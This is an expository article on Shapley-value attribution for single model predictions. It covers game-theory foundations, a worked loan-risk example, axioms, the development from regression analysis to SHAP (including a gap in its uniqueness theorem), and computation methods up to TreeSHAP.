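# Shapley-value explanations of individual predictions and their use in generating counterfactual data points

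## Explaining one prediction with Shapley's 1953 rule

A Shapley-value explanation divides a single prediction of a machine-learning model among the model's input features. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the dividing rule in 1953 as a way to share the payoff of a game among cooperating players, and researchers applied it to models much later. The best-known family of methods that use it is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which dates from 2017. Since 2019, researchers have also combined these explanations with counterfactual data points, which are altered versions of an input that the model would classify differently. Some use Shapley scores to choose which features to alter, while others use altered inputs to compute better scores.

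### Models, predictions and decisions

A model here is a function that takes a list of values describing one case, called features, and returns a number, the prediction. A bank's model might take an applicant's income, debts and payment history and return the estimated risk that the applicant will fail to repay. Developers fit the function to records of past cases instead of writing it by hand. The fitted function can contain millions of connected variables, so a person who inspects it learns almost nothing about why it returned 0.9 for one applicant and 0.1 for another.

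A threshold turns a prediction into a decision. For example, a bank may refuse every application with an estimated risk above 0.5. If it lowers the threshold to 0.3, it also refuses applicants with estimated risks between 0.3 and 0.5, even though their predictions have not changed.

Developers and regulators mostly ask about the model as a whole, such as how often it errs or which features affect its predictions most on average. An applicant who was refused wants to know about that one refusal. The answers can differ, because income may have the largest effect on predictions across all applicants and still play no part in the refusal of someone who earns plenty. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, sort explanations by purpose in a similar way. Developers and the institutions that use a model have to justify its use by its record over the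 whole population. An explanation of one decision is for the person concerned, who may want to overturn a past decision or change a future one. In the United States, a lender who denies credit must send the applicant a notice with the principal reason, as Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) point out in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*.

### Scores, counterfactuals and contrasts

One of two common ways to explain a prediction is to use an attribution method, which gives every feature a number called its attribution score. A score of 0.45 for debt means that, according to the method, debt adds 0.45 to this applicant's estimated risk, relative to some reference level.

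A counterfactual explanation describes an altered case that receives a different prediction. In the standard example, from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, and the applicant learns that the bank would have offered it at £45,000. The altered applicant, identical except for income, is the counterfactual data point, or "counterfactual". It should also be close to the original. Wachter and colleagues use the philosophers' phrase "closest possible world" for the smallest change that gets the desired result, but they add that several fairly close alternatives may help a person more than the single closest one.

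A counterfactual chosen only for closeness can be impossible, such as a 25-year-old with thirty years of work experience, so researchers also want counterfactuals to be plausible. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) defines a plausible counterfactual as one whose feature values lie within the distribution of the data and are not outliers. Many researchers also prefer a sparse counterfactual, one that changes few features. The benchmark *CEL* (2026) measures these properties by the success rate in reaching the target prediction, the distance from the original, the fraction of features changed, and the likelihood of the altered point under a statistical model of the data. Improving one measure can worsen another, since the nearest point on the other side of the threshold may describe a person who could not exist. No measure of distance is neutral either, because someone has to decide how many pounds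 of income are equivalent to one missed payment.

A person who receives a counterfactual may still be unable to use it. Ustun and colleagues define recourse as a person's ability to get a better decision from a fixed model by changing features they can act on. They separate these features from immutable ones. Nobody can lower their age or undo a doctorate, for example. Their hypothetical notice to a refused applicant lists changes such as cutting current debt from $3,250 to $1,000. Other definitions exist, and *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) proposes to unite them by requiring both an explanation of why the bank refused the loan and a recommendation on how to get one in future. Attribution scores seem to provide the explanation and counterfactuals the recommendation, which is one reason to want both.

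Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed philosophical and psychological research on explanation and concluded that people ask contrastive questions of the form "why P and not Q?". P is what happened, and Q, which Miller calls the foil, is something that did not happen and is often left unstated by the person asking. Miller's example is a program that sorts pictures of arthropods by their legs, eyes, wings and stingers. An explanation of why a creature is a bee and not a fly would mention the stinger and the four wings but not the six legs, because a fly also has six. If the foil is a spider instead, the legs become relevant, even though the creature and the program are the same.

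A counterfactual data point is a concrete case with the other outcome, so it provides its own comparison. Attribution scores also need a comparison, though less visibly, because they divide the difference between two predictions among the input features. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) give the example of software that grades a student's work B+. They argue that the sensible comparison is with work that got an A-, not with everything the class handed in.

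### The rule

Shapley developed his rule for game theory, not for explaining predictions. In *A Value for n-Person Games* (1953), he wanted to measure what the prospect of playing a game is worth to each player. Game theory assumed that players could evaluate every prospect they might face, and having to play a game is one such prospect. From John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the theory, he took the assumptions that payoffs are objective and transferable between players and that a table of what each group can earn describes the game well enough.

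That table is the value function. A cooperative game consists of n players and a rule v that gives a payoff v(S) for every coalition S, where a coalition is any subset of the players. The empty coalition's payoff is normally zero. If it isn't, subtracting it from every payoff makes it zero without changing any player's contribution to any coalition (*Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, 2026).

Suppose all n players cooperate and earn v(N), where N is the set of all players. A player's marginal contribution is the amount by which the payoff rises when that player joins, which depends on who is already there. Paying each player their marginal contribution to the full group can require more than v(N). Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in their course slides *The Shapley Value*, use a game in which the full group earns 1 and every smaller group earns nothing. Removing any player from the full group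 lowers the payoff by 1, so each player's marginal contribution to it is 1. Paying everyone that amount would require n, but the group earns only 1.

Shapley's solution amounts to letting the players arrive one at a time, recording what each adds on arrival, and averaging over all the orders in which they could arrive. With n players there are n! orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and the Shapley value of player i is

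φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)], summed over all n! orders,

where P is the set of players who arrive before i in the given order. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the result as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

Many orders put the same players ahead of i, so it saves work to group them. If the coalition S arrives before i, its members can do so in |S|! different orders, where |S| is the number of players in S, and the players who come after i can arrive in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. This gives the form that most papers print:

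φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all coalitions S without i.

The factorials in the formula give every coalition size the same total weight, split equally among the coalitions of that size. With three players, a player's contribution has weight 1/3 when it joins nobody, 1/6 when it joins either one of the others alone, and 1/3 when it joins both.

### A loan application

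To apply the rule to a prediction, let the features be the players. Take a model with just two of them. D is 1 if the applicant has high debt and 0 if not, and M is 1 if the applicant has missed payments and 0 if not. The estimated risk is

f = 0.1 + 0.3D + 0.2M + 0.3DM.

The final term adds 0.3 only when high debt and missed payments occur together. The bank rejects applications with a risk above 0.5. Our applicant has both problems, written as (1,1), so the risk is 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.9 and the bank rejects the application.

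We compare the applicant with a single reference point, the application (0,0), which has neither problem. Its predicted risk is 0.1, so the amount to divide is the gap between the two predictions, 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

Features in a coalition keep the applicant's values, and the rest take the reference point's values. The coalition's payoff is the risk of this mixed application minus the reference risk of 0.1. Merrick and Taly call this a single-reference game, and *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) calls the resulting scores Baseline Shapley.

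| Features present | Mixed application (D, M) | Risk | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0,0) | 0.1 | 0 |
| D | (1,0) | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| M | (0,1) | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| D and M | (1,1) | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Two players can arrive in two orders. If debt comes first, it adds 0.3, and the missed payments then add the remaining 0.5. If the missed payments come first, they add 0.2, and debt then adds 0.6.

| Order | D adds | M adds | Total |
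|---|---|---|---|
| D, then M | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| M, then D | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.8 |

Debt gets a score of 0.45 and missed payments a score of 0.35. The feature added second gets all of the 0.3 for the combination. Each is added second half the time, so each score includes 0.15 from the combination.

The same table contains the applicant's counterfactuals. All three other applications fall below the threshold, and two of them, (0,1) and (1,0), differ from the applicant in only one feature. The applicant can pay off a debt but cannot undo a late payment, so only (0,1) offers recourse, at least until the record is wiped. Clearing the debt would lower the risk from 0.9 to 0.3. This drop of 0.6 is what debt adds in one of the two orders, whereas debt's score is the average over both. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) make the general point in *Problems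 with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that the effect of changing one input is only one of the contributions that go into the average.

The scores don't depend on the threshold. If the bank rejected everyone above 0.25, the applicant would have to change both features to get the loan, but the scores would still be 0.45 and 0.35. Explaining the decision instead of the risk, with 1 for a rejection and 0 for an acceptance, would take the threshold into account. At the bank's actual threshold, only (1,1) leads to rejection, so each feature adds 1 when it arrives second and 0 when it arrives first. Both features then score 0.5, and debt no longer ranks higher. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found similar disagreements between the scores for a probability, its log odds and the accept-or-reject decision, including over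 which feature matters most.

### Four axioms and why they leave one rule

Averaging over orders is one of several schemes that sound reasonable. The case for Shapley's rule rests on axioms, which are conditions one might want any division to satisfy, and on a proof that only his rule satisfies them all. Researchers still give this as the reason to use it. "A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" (2017), which introduced SHAP, restates the conditions as three properties, but *TopoSHAP* (2026), a method for neural networks on topological data, returns to the classical four. The easiest way to see what each axiom does is to drop it and see which rival scheme satisfies the rest.

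Efficiency means that the shares add up to the full amount, v(N) − v(∅). For a prediction, the scores must add up to the gap between the prediction and the reference output. Without this axiom, one could score each feature by what it adds when it arrives last. Debt would then get 0.6 and missed payments 0.5, which total 1.1, although the gap is only 0.8.

Under symmetry, two players who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them get the same share. This rules out always adding players in one fixed order. A bank that always counted debt first would report 0.3 for debt and 0.5 for missed payments. These shares are efficient, but they depend partly on the order the bank chose.

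The null player axiom gives zero to a player who adds nothing to any coalition. Without this axiom, the bank could split the gap equally among all features. If the applicant's telephone number were then added to the form and the model ignored it, the number would still get a third of 0.8, or about 0.27.

Additivity requires that if every coalition's payoff in one game is the sum of its payoffs in two other games with the same players, each player's share in that game is also the sum of their shares in the other two. Many papers state a slightly stronger condition, linearity, which also covers multiplying a game by a constant. If a model sums the outputs of two smaller models, one can score the features in each smaller model separately and add the scores. Without additivity, a rule could split the gap equally among the features that make any difference, which gives 0.4 and 0.4 for our applicant.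 Kumar and colleagues construct a rule of this type to show how much the uniqueness of the Shapley value depends on additivity.

Additivity is also the axiom that people dispute. Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook that calls it "mathematically convenient", and they point out that the sum of two games has no very obvious meaning. Sundararajan and Najmi view it more favorably, arguing that because attribution forces a model into the shape of a sum, it should preserve any additive structure the model already has. That seems right for models that are nearly additive. It is less persuasive for a term like 0.3DM, where neither feature has any effect without the other and the equal split is largely a convention.

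Shapley himself had only three axioms. According to Sobolev's encyclopedia entry *Shapley value*, which sets out the original list, his efficiency axiom also covered null players. It required the members of a group T to share exactly v(T) whenever adding players from outside T never changes a coalition's payoff. This condition holds both for the set of all players and for that set without a null player. The two sets have the same total payoff, so the null player's share is zero.

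The proof that only one rule satisfies the axioms breaks a game into simpler ones called unanimity games. In the unanimity game for a group R, a coalition earns a fixed amount c if it includes all of R and nothing otherwise. The axioms determine the shares in such a game. Players outside R never make a difference, so they get zero. Players inside R are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, and since the shares must sum to c, each gets c divided by the size of R. Every cooperative game is a sum of unanimity games in exactly one way, and additivity then fixes the shares in the whole game. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) gives the full proof. It remains to check that averaging over orders satisfies the axioms, which is easy. For instance, the contributions in any single order add up to the total, so their averages do too.

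The loan model is already written as a sum of this kind. The term 0.3D is a unanimity game for debt alone, 0.2M for missed payments alone, and 0.3DM for the pair. Debt gets 0.3 + 0.15 and missed payments get 0.2 + 0.15. These are the same scores as before, but this method doesn't require listing any orders.

Any scheme that gives each player a weighted average of their marginal contributions, with weights that stay the same from game to game, satisfies linearity and the null player axiom. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) includes this result and adds that symmetry requires the weights to depend only on the size of the coalition. Of the weights that remain, only Shapley's satisfy efficiency.

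### What the axioms leave open

All of this assumes that the game is already defined. A bank with a model and an applicant still has to choose a value function. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) states that Shapley values are unique only for a given model, input and value function. Sundararajan and Najmi identified a series of published methods that all use Shapley's formula but give very different scores, which in their words makes the uniqueness result "meaningless". That is a little strong, since the result still holds once the game is fixed. But it doesn't determine which game to use, and defining one for a prediction involves two choices.

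Applying Shapley's rule to a model requires deciding what counts as an absent feature. A group of players can work without an absent member, but a model with two inputs cannot run on one, so the absent feature still needs a value. In the loan example, that value came from the reference point. The usual alternative is to take values from each of a collection of reference points, known as background data, and average the predictions. Researchers disagree on whether the filled-in values should depend on the features that are present. They do under a conditional value function but not under a marginal one. Debt and missed payments tend to go together in real records, so filling in one without regard to the other will produce some applications that the bank would rarely see.

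The other choice is the foil, the case to compare the prediction with. Suppose the applicant asks why the bank refused them but gave a loan to a neighbour who also missed payments but has little debt. The reference point is then (0,1), with a risk of 0.3, and the gap to divide is 0.6. Both people missed payments, so that feature makes no difference to any coalition and scores 0, while debt scores 0.6. If the neighbour had been in debt with a clean record, (1,0), debt would have scored 0 and missed payments 0.5. The score for debt can therefore be 0, 0.45 or 0.6 depending on the reference point, even though the applicant, the model and the rule are the same.

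Merrick and Taly proved that, with several reference points, the scores are the average of the scores from each reference point separately. If half the comparisons are with (0,0) and half with (0,1), debt scores 0.525 and missed payments 0.175, which add up to the difference between 0.9 and the average reference risk of 0.2. No application in the example has a risk of 0.2. Many methods compare a prediction with the average over all the data. Kumar and colleagues object that this average may be an outcome that no actual case has, and so one that nobody was expecting.

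Merrick and Taly also tried two comparisons on a model they had trained on records from Lending Club, an American lender. They picked a high-income borrower the model turned down, with a predicted default risk of 0.28. In the comparison with all applications, whose average risk was 0.14, the borrower's income, credit score and debt-to-income ratio each scored 0.00 to two decimal places. In the comparison with accepted applications only, whose average risk was 0.05, the same features scored 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts scored highest both times, at 0.10 and 0.11. A borrower who wanted to know why other people got loans would have concluded from the first comparison alone that income and debt played no part.

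## From regression analysis to SHAP, 2001 to 2017

Statisticians used Shapley's rule to divide the accuracy of a whole model before anyone applied it to a single prediction. They applied it to linear regression, which predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of variables called predictors. If two predictors tend to rise and fall together, the weight on one depends heavily on whether the other is in the regression, so the weights are a poor guide to which predictor matters more. Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001), in *Analysis of regression in game theory approach*, point out that a useful predictor can appear to make a negative contribution to the fit. They therefore treated the predictors as players in a game, where a coalition's payoff is R², the share of the outcome's variance that a regression on those predictors alone explains.

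According to Pintér's *Regression games*, Chevan and Sutherland had already divided R² in the same way in 1991, without realising that they were using the Shapley value. Stufken pointed this out a year later, and Lipovetsky and Conklin knew of neither paper. Pintér also gives an example with three predictors, here named A, B and C, and an outcome whose variance is 1.

| Predictors in the regression | Variance explained |
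|---|---|
| A | 0 |
| B | 1/4 |
| C | 1/3 |
| A and B | 1/3 |
| A and C | 1/3 |
| B and C | 3/8 |
| A, B and C | 2/5 |

Predictor A explains no variance by itself, but adding it to B raises the share of variance explained from 1/4 to 1/3. B and C overlap, because they explain 1/4 and 1/3 separately but only 3/8 together. Averaging each predictor's added share over the six orders in which the three can enter the model gives about 0.02 for A, 0.17 for B and 0.21 for C, which add up to the 0.4 that all three explain together.

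Each row of the table is a separate regression. Three predictors require seven regressions, and twenty require more than a million. The scores also describe the fit over all the data, so they can't explain why a particular applicant was refused.

### From the fit to a single prediction

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, applied the Shapley value to a different payoff. The players are the feature values of one case, and a coalition's payoff is the change in the expected prediction when only the values in that coalition are known. The textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko with introducing Shapley values for single predictions.

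Earlier methods that worked on any model varied one feature at a time and recorded the average change in the prediction. Štrumbelj and Kononenko show how this fails with a model that returns 1 if either of its two inputs is 1. When both inputs are 1, hiding either one makes no difference, because the other still guarantees a 1. Both inputs therefore score 0, even though together they are the entire reason for the output.

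The remedy is to hide every subset of the features. In a 2009 version of their method, the two researchers retrained the model on each subset, much as in the regression work. Retraining requires the training data and the learning algorithm, and the retrained models are not the model that made the prediction. In 2010 they kept the original model and averaged its predictions over the possible values of the hidden features. With both inputs hidden, the average output over the four possible cases is 3/4. Revealing either input raises it to 1, and revealing the other adds nothing. Each input therefore scores 1/8, the average of the 1/4 it adds when revealed first and the 0 it adds when revealed second.

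They assigned an effect to every combination of features and split each effect equally among the features involved. They hadn't started from Shapley's formula, but they proved that the resulting scores were Shapley values. In the loan model, the same equal split gave debt and missed payments 0.15 each for their combination.

The method needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it can compare models of different types on the same case. Štrumbelj and Kononenko did this for a woman travelling third class on the Titanic. A neural network gave her a lower chance of survival than a simpler probabilistic model did, and the scores showed that the difference came from her class of travel, which counted much more heavily against her in the network. They also explained a logistic regression that had failed to learn a pattern in artificial data. None of the features got a significant score, although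 three of them determined the outcome. These scores correctly explain the model, but they would mislead anyone who took them for an explanation of the data.

The 2010 method gave every possible feature value equal weight. In *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2013) gave common values more weight. They defined the payoff with a conditional value function and then assumed that the features were independent to make it computable. SHAP later used the same simplification.

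They also tested whether the scores helped people understand a model. They gave 122 computer science students seven examples with a model's predictions and asked them to predict its output for four more. The students used pencil and paper and had eight minutes per set. One set was about how often crickets chirp and the other about how many insects an insecticide kills. Every student worked first without scores and then with them. For 56 students the second task repeated the first, so practice alone could explain an improvement. The other 66 switched sets and also made smaller errors with the scores. Among the first-year students in this group, the average rank of the errors fell from 30.75 to 21.25 on the cricket set and from 28.25 to 23.75 on the insecticide set.

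This is decent evidence that scores can help people predict what a simple model will do. However, few models used for lending are as simple as this one, in which the number of chirps depended only on temperature. The other two features scored 0 in every example, so the students could see at once which columns to ignore.

### Replacing inputs at random

In 2016, Datta, Sen and Zick's *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* approached the problem through discrimination. Its example is a removals firm whose hiring model uses gender and the ability to lift heavy weights, which are correlated. To test whether the model relies on gender, an analyst replaces each woman's recorded gender with a random value and finds that the share of women hired stays at 20%. Randomising lifting ability raises women's hiring by 20%, so the model relies on lifting ability. A correlation between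 gender and hiring would not have revealed this.

The players in Quantitative Input Influence are the model's inputs. The payoff of a coalition is the change in some "quantity of interest" when random values replace the inputs in that coalition. This quantity can be one person's outcome, a group's acceptance rate or the gap between two groups. Datta and colleagues needed coalitions for much the same reason as Štrumbelj and Kononenko. They trained a model to predict which people in a census dataset earned more than $50,000 a year. For more than half of the 19,537 people they examined, no single input influenced the outcome when it was randomised on its own.

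Datta and colleagues' coalitions contain the inputs whose values are replaced, whereas Štrumbelj and Kononenko's contain the inputs that keep their values. For a single prediction, both methods give the same scores if they draw replacement values from the same distribution. This is because the scores average over every order of adding inputs, and reversing such an order gives an order of removing them. Datta and colleagues also mention replacing a person's inputs with those of one other person to find out why their outcomes differed, as in the comparison with a neighbour in the loan example.

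They justified Shapley's rule with a different set of axioms. Additivity, they wrote, "makes little intuitive sense" here, because it would mean that multiplying the quantity of interest by a constant multiplies every score by the same constant. This objection is odd, since anyone who switches from fractions to percentages would want the scores to scale accordingly. They relied instead on a 1985 result by the game theorist Peyton Young, who kept efficiency and symmetry and added monotonicity. Monotonicity means that if a player contributes at least as much to every coalition in one game as in another, the player's share in the first game must be at least as large. Only Shapley's rule satisfies all three axioms, and it is additive, so the three together imply additivity.

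### One form for six methods

By 2017 there were several ways to score the features of a prediction, but no agreed reason to choose one over another. Lundberg and Lee proposed SHAP as an answer in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). Van Batenburg reports in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) that their paper had over 29,000 citations on Google Scholar. This count reflects how much researchers, including critics, write about SHAP, but not how many institutions use it to explain decisions.

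Lundberg and Lee treat an explanation as a small model in its own right. An additive explanation model has the form

g(z') = φ₀ + Σ φᵢz'ᵢ, summed over M simplified features,

where z'ᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. A simplified feature can be an ordinary one, such as debt, or something a person can recognise in more complicated data, such as a patch of an image. A mapping, written hₓ, turns each list of ones and zeros back into an input that the original model can process.

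For the refused applicant in the loan example, the explanation model is g = 0.1 + 0.45z'₁ + 0.35z'₂, where z'₁ stands for debt and z'₂ for missed payments. It matches the bank's model when both features are present (0.9) and when neither is (0.1). But it gives 0.55 for debt alone and 0.45 for missed payments alone, while the bank's model gives 0.4 and 0.3. An additive model has no term for the combination of the two features, so it can't match all four cases. A reader who uses it to predict the effect of clearing the debt will be wrong by 0.15.

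Lundberg and Lee show that six existing methods produce explanations of this form. One is LIME, which fits a simple model to the original model's predictions for many altered versions of the input, giving more weight to versions close to that input. Another is DeepLIFT, which compares a neural network's response to an input with its response to a reference point and passes the difference back through the layers to the features. Layer-wise relevance propagation, also for neural networks, is equivalent to DeepLIFT with a particular reference point. The other three are the Shapley methods described above. Lundberg and Lee say the regression method compares predictions for one input, but Kumar and colleagues note that Lipovetsky and Conklin divided R².

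The six methods share a form but can give different scores. To choose among them, Lundberg and Lee state three properties that the scores should have.

Local accuracy requires that φ₀ and the scores of the features present add up to the prediction, so it is efficiency under another name.

Missingness requires a score of zero for any feature that is absent from the input being explained, such as a word that doesn't occur in a document. It is easily confused with the null player axiom, which concerns features that don't affect the prediction. Missingness has no effect on the scores for a loan application with every box filled in.

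Consistency is Young's monotonicity applied to models. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before to every coalition, the feature's score must not fall. A rule that splits the gap equally among all features that make any difference violates this. In the loan example, that rule gives debt 0.4. Deleting the term 0.2M from the bank's model shrinks the gap from 0.8 to 0.6, so debt's share drops to 0.3, even though debt still adds 0.3 without missed payments and 0.6 with them. Shapley's rule gives debt 0.45 in both models.

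### The theorem and its missing condition

Lundberg and Lee's central theorem is that only one additive explanation model has all three properties, and that its scores are the Shapley values. They derive it from Young's result. Young's proof also requires symmetry, but Lundberg and Lee claim this condition is redundant in their setting.

Local accuracy, missingness and consistency do not imply symmetry. Van Batenburg gives a counterexample and restates the theorem with symmetry as a fourth property, and the online comment *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information* identifies the same error. The bank that always counts debt first is also a counterexample. Its scores of 0.3 and 0.5 add up to the gap and no feature is missing, so the scores satisfy local accuracy and missingness. They also satisfy consistency, because each score is the feature's contribution to one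 particular coalition and can't fall if all the feature's contributions hold steady or rise. Only symmetry rules this scheme out. Lundberg and Lee had listed symmetry as an assumption a year earlier, in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016).

The repair is simple, and most people will accept symmetry. But someone with outside knowledge, for instance that debts usually come before missed payments, might have a good reason to count debt first.

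Lundberg and Lee do state the theorem's second condition, that it holds "for a given simplified input mapping", meaning once the value function is fixed. SHAP's definition uses a conditional value function, with the average output as φ₀.

Suppose that half of the bank's past applicants had neither problem and the other half had both. The average risk is then 0.5, and the gap for our applicant is 0.4. Under a conditional value function, debt implies missed payments and vice versa, so either feature alone raises the expected risk to 0.9 and each scores 0.2. Under a marginal value function, the link is not used, so when one problem is known, the other is present in only half the cases. Debt alone then raises the expected risk to 0.65 and missed payments alone to 0.6, which gives scores of 0.225 and 0.175. Both pairs of scores have every property in the corrected theorem, so the theorem does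 not determine which pair the applicant should get.

### Linear models

For a linear model the scores have a simple formula. Let f(x) = b + Σ wⱼxⱼ, and assume that the features are independent. When only the features in S are present, the others take their average values, so the expected prediction is

b + Σ wⱼxⱼ (over j in S) + Σ wⱼE[xⱼ] (over j not in S).

Adding feature i to S replaces wᵢE[xᵢ] with wᵢxᵢ and leaves everything else as it was. Its marginal contribution is therefore the same for every coalition, and so is the average:

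φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]).

The formula for linear models is older than SHAP. Štrumbelj and Kononenko call the quantity "situational importance", a term they take from a 1982 book on regression, and present their method as a generalisation of it to models whose features interact. With a marginal value function, the formula holds even when the features are correlated, because a linear model's average prediction depends only on each feature's average.

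For example, let the estimated risk be 0.5 − 0.01 × income + 0.1 × missed payments, with income in thousands of pounds. The average applicant earns £30,000 and has missed one payment, so the average risk is 0.3. Someone who earns £20,000 and has missed three payments has a risk of 0.6. The score for income is −0.01 × (20 − 30) = 0.1, and the score for missed payments is 0.1 × (3 − 1) = 0.2. The scores add up to 0.3, the difference between this person's risk and the average. The starting value φ₀ has to be the average prediction, 0.3. Lundberg and Lee give it as the constant b, here 0.5, which would make the total 0.8 instead of 0.6.

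In this model, a feature's score also measures the effect of changing that feature to its average. If the applicant's income rose to the average, the risk would fall by exactly 0.1. This does not hold in models with interactions, such as the first loan model.

### The 2017 experiments

Lundberg and Lee supported their theorem with two small user studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. They assumed that a good explanation should match the one given by people who understand the model, and asked participants to divide the credit for an output among the model's inputs.

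In one study, 30 people divided the sickness score of a patient with a fever and a cough between the two symptoms. The score was 2 for both symptoms together, 5 for either one alone and 0 for neither. Shapley's rule gives each symptom 1 point. In the other study, 52 people read a story about three men who were paid according to the best score any of them achieved. The men got 5, 4 and 0 questions right and earned $5 between them. Shapley's rule gives them $3, $2 and nothing, respectively.

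Lundberg and Lee took the most common answer in each study and found that it agreed much more strongly with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. This is limited support, because the most common of 30 answers may be a minority view, and sharing out prize money is close to the problem Shapley designed his rule for. Unlike the 122 students, the participants also didn't have to use the scores for anything, and using them can mislead. In the sickness example, both symptoms have positive scores, so a patient might expect to improve by getting rid of one, but curing the cough alone would raise the sickness score from 2 to 5.

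A third experiment came closer to using scores to build altered inputs. Lundberg and Lee took a neural network that recognises handwritten digits and tried to change its prediction for an image of an 8 to a 3 by masking 20% of the pixels, chosen by attribution score. Over 20 random images, better estimates of the Shapley values shifted the odds further towards 3. They measured only how far the prediction moved, not whether the masked images were close to the originals or plausible as handwriting. They had to estimate the scores, using 50,000 samples for SHAP, because an exact calculation over every subset of the pixels was infeasible.

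## Computing the scores, from sampling to verified bounds

Shapley's formula uses the payoff of every coalition, and d features form 2^d coalitions. The loan model has four coalitions, but the 784 pixels of an image in Lundberg and Lee's digit experiment form about 10^236. Each payoff may also require many predictions, because a marginal value function averages over the background data. With ten features and 100 reference points, explaining one borrower's prediction takes 1,024 × 100, or about 100,000, predictions. According to *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, a calculation of this size for 9,000 borrowers ran for about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

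An algorithm with access only to the model's outputs has to evaluate every coalition to compute exact scores, because every coalition has a positive weight in the formula and changing a single payoff changes the scores. Faster methods either accept some error or use knowledge of how the model works inside.

### Sampling orders

A score is an average over orders, so a random sample of orders gives an estimate of it. Štrumbelj and Kononenko estimated their scores this way, and Datta and colleagues arrived at nearly the same procedure. To score debt, the algorithm draws a random order of the features and a random reference point. It builds a mixed application with the applicant's values for the features before debt and the reference point's values for the rest. It then switches debt to the applicant's value, records the change in the prediction, and repeats with new draws. The estimate is the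 average of the recorded changes.

The estimate is right on average, and its standard error is σ/√m, where m is the number of draws and σ is the standard deviation of the recorded changes. In the loan example, debt adds 0.3 or 0.6 with equal probability, so σ is 0.15. A hundred draws give a standard error of 0.015. Each further decimal place of precision requires a hundred times as many draws, so ten thousand give 0.0015.

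The number of features doesn't appear in this formula, which is why sampling works on large inputs. But small scores can be hard to estimate with a low relative error. For example, suppose a model returns 1 when all 20 of its features are present and 0 otherwise. Each feature makes a difference only when it is added last, which happens in 1/20 of the orders, so its score is 0.05 and σ is about 0.22. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the score takes 1,900 draws.

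Two refinements take little extra computation. The first is to go through each order from start to finish, so that d + 1 predictions give a contribution for every feature. The contributions in an order then add up to the gap, whereas separate estimates for each feature may not. The second is to follow each order with its reverse. If two features interact, each comes after the other in one of the two orders, so averaging the orders gives each feature half of their joint effect. If a model's features interact only in pairs, a single order and its reverse therefore give the exact scores for a given reference point, however many features there are.

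### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced together with SHAP, obtains all the scores from one regression. Like LIME, it fits an additive model to the predictions for many mixed inputs. LIME's weights for these inputs were a matter of judgement, but Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights make the regression return Shapley values. The scores are the numbers φᵢ that minimise

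Σ π(S) × [v(S) − Σ φᵢ (over i in S)]², summed over all coalitions S,

with the weights

π(S) = (d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|)],

where C(d, |S|) is the number of coalitions of the same size as S. For the empty coalition and the full one, the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite. This means that the additive model must match the original exactly in those two cases, so the scores have to add up to the whole gap.

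In the loan model, d is 2 and each single-feature coalition has a weight of 1/(2 × 1 × 1) = 1/2. The regression finds the two scores that add up to 0.8 and are closest to the separate gains of 0.3 and 0.2. Those gains add up to 0.5, which is 0.3 short. Because the weights are equal, splitting the shortfall equally minimizes the squared error and gives scores of 0.45 and 0.35.

With more features, a coalition's weight depends strongly on its size. Among ten features, a coalition of one or nine has a weight of 1/10 and a coalition of five has a weight of 1/700. A coalition of one shows what a feature does alone and a coalition of nine shows what the missing feature would add last, but a coalition of five mixes the effects of five features. LIME, in contrast, gives little weight to nearly empty coalitions. While writing their paper, Lundberg and Lee discovered that a 1988 econometrics chapter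 by Charnes and colleagues already contained an equivalent minimisation.

A regression over all coalitions takes no less computation than the original formula. Kernel SHAP saves time by sampling coalitions, and it uses the samples efficiently because each prediction helps to determine every feature's score. Lundberg and Lee compared it with order sampling on two decision trees, one that used all of its 10 features and one that used only 3 of 100. They repeated each estimate 200 times at every sample size. Kernel SHAP reached similar accuracy with fewer predictions, particularly when they added a penalty that favours scores of zero. They explained only one input per tree, so the test doesn't show how large the advantage is for other inputs or models.

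Scores from sampled coalitions still add up to the gap because the regression constrains their sum. A correct total is therefore no evidence that the individual scores are accurate.

### TreeSHAP

A decision tree applies a series of tests to the features, and each path ends at a leaf that holds a prediction. Tree ensembles such as random forests combine many trees. TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues described in 2020, does not need to list coalitions, because each leaf depends only on the features along its path. It has two versions, which can give different scores.

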